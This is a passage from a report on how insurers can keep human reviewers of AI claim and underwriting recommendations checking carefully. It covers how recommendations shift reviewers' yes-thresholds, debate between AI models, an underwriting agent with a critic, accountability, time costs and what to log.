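
*H* is how often someone says yes when the right answer is yes, and *F* is how often they say yes when it is no. *Z* converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. A lower *c* means the person says yes on weaker evidence.

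Bare recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. To see what that could mean, imagine a medical reviewer with 100 claims in which the crash caused the injury and 100 in which it didn't. Without AI, she blames the crash in 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. If her sensitivity stays the same, the measured shifts would have these effects:

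| | Injuries correctly blamed on the crash | Injuries wrongly blamed on the crash | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80 | 20 | 160 |
| Recommendation | 85 | 26 | 159 |
| Recommendation with explanation | 88 | 31 | 157 |

When she sees explanations, her accuracy barely changes, but she wrongly blames the crash about 50% more often. If the question were instead whether the disc was already damaged, the same shift toward wrongly answering yes would produce more wrong denials. An insurer that tracks only accuracy would miss the increase in these errors.

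People who saw only evidence had about the same threshold for saying yes as people without AI. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices to the shift caused by recommendations, because participants who knew more about the task were better at it but did not set a different threshold. These "experts" were members of the public, not professionals, so the result is only suggestive for physicians. The shift also may not have been harmful, since people without AI were quite reluctant to say yes and recommendations moved them somewhat closer to a neutral threshold.

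### A second model that argues back

Another option is to have one AI model challenge another. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model argued for opposite answers to science and technology questions. Non-expert human judges improved from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after. Judges didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer. An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a rise from 63.2% to 70.1%.

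These gains are real but modest, since guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time. Debate also suits questions that people initially get badly wrong. If claims software is right 95% of the time, a model that must always oppose it will argue for the wrong answer in 95% of cases. If that model is persuasive, it could lead approvers to stop many correct decisions.

The insurance system in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) avoids this by allowing its critic to report no problems. An AI agent drafts a recommendation on whether to insure a business, the critic checks the draft against the application and the insurer's guidelines, and the agent revises it before an underwriter decides. In one case, a restaurant's application said it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The critic caught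 the contradiction after the agent missed it.

On 500 curated cases, the critic raised the accuracy of the recommendations from 92% to 96%. It caught 87% of genuine problems, and about one in eight of its objections was mistaken. The agent and critic used the same underlying model, which seems unpromising given Li and Hai's results on repeated votes. The critic probably helped because it had a different job, checking each stated fact against the documents. It would lose that advantage if a document were missing.

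All of those figures describe the software. Roy and Singh measured how long underwriters took and collected their comments, but treated the experts' decisions as correct by definition. They didn't test whether the critic helps underwriters catch more errors, and it could lead them to catch fewer. Without the critic, accuracy is 92%, so 40 of the 500 recommendations are wrong. If underwriters stop 60% of those, 16 get through. With the critic, 20 are wrong, but if underwriters trust it so much that they stop only 20% of those, 16 still get through.

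### Naming the person accountable

Putting a name on each decision is easy, and some state laws already require it in denial letters. There is little direct evidence that it makes people check AI better. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment, varies who is accountable for an AI tool's errors while participants forecast demand for a product, but it runs until December 2027.

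Judging by the earlier experiments on pairs, a name probably does most when someone later tells that person what they missed.

### Costs in time and goodwill

The studies measured time in very different tasks, so these figures show only roughly what each change might cost.

| Change | Time | Reviewers' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | About 5 minutes instead of 2 for eight suggestions, among students who didn't accept them all | Ophthalmologists in research cited by Mastrianni and colleagues disliked having to justify decisions |
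| Own answer first | Slower than seeing the AI first, in one experiment under time pressure | Users found such systems less useful |
| Evidence only | 48.5 seconds per puzzle instead of 28.9 with a bare recommendation; no extra time in the emergency simulation | Medical providers liked information plus a recommendation best, but some thought recommendations could bias them |
| Debate between models | About 11 minutes per claim about COVID-19 | No figures |
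| Underwriting critic | About 5 extra minutes of processing and $0.26 per case | Positive comments, but no measure of acceptance |

Lengthening each review can delay answers by much more than the time added to the review. If showing reviewers only the evidence lengthened a one-hour review by the same proportion as it lengthened work on Benk and Miller's puzzles, the review would take about 1 hour 40 minutes. A reviewer who was busy half the time would then be busy 84% of the time. In the simple queue model used earlier, the average wait for an answer would rise from 2 working hours to more than 10, so the insurer would need more reviewers.

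Reviewers may also resist the changes that work best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which people often found the measures that most reduced overreliance on AI to be frustrating or cumbersome. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI played devil's advocate in group decisions. One junior member felt less alone in disagreeing, but another thought it wasn't worth the energy if the outcome would be the same. Insurers can limit the burden by reserving these steps for questions that could change a large claim, such as whether the claimant needs a second operation.

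### What to log

The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, recommends recording reviewers' decisions, what they considered, and any challenge they made to the AI. Roy and Singh's system logs the AI's analysis and the underwriter's actions. Claimants' lawyers may obtain such records, as the patients suing UnitedHealth are doing with staff performance reviews. Insurers therefore have some reason not to measure catch rates, which gives regulators some reason to require it.

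For each large claim, an insurer should link the following to the exact version of the recommendation that the approvers saw:

- Adjuster: first and final answers on coverage, fault and amount; records opened; reasons for agreeing or objecting.
- Medical reviewer: first and final answers on cause, severity and treatment; scans and notes opened; reasons, and any missing evidence requested.
- Fallback approver: the same items as the person replaced, plus the time left when the request arrived.
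- Manager who settles disagreements: each side's objection, the decision and the reason for it.
- Person who runs the tests: the planted error, who caught it, who suspected a test, and proof that no payment or letter went out.
- Auditor: what later evidence showed about the decision, and when each approver learned of it.
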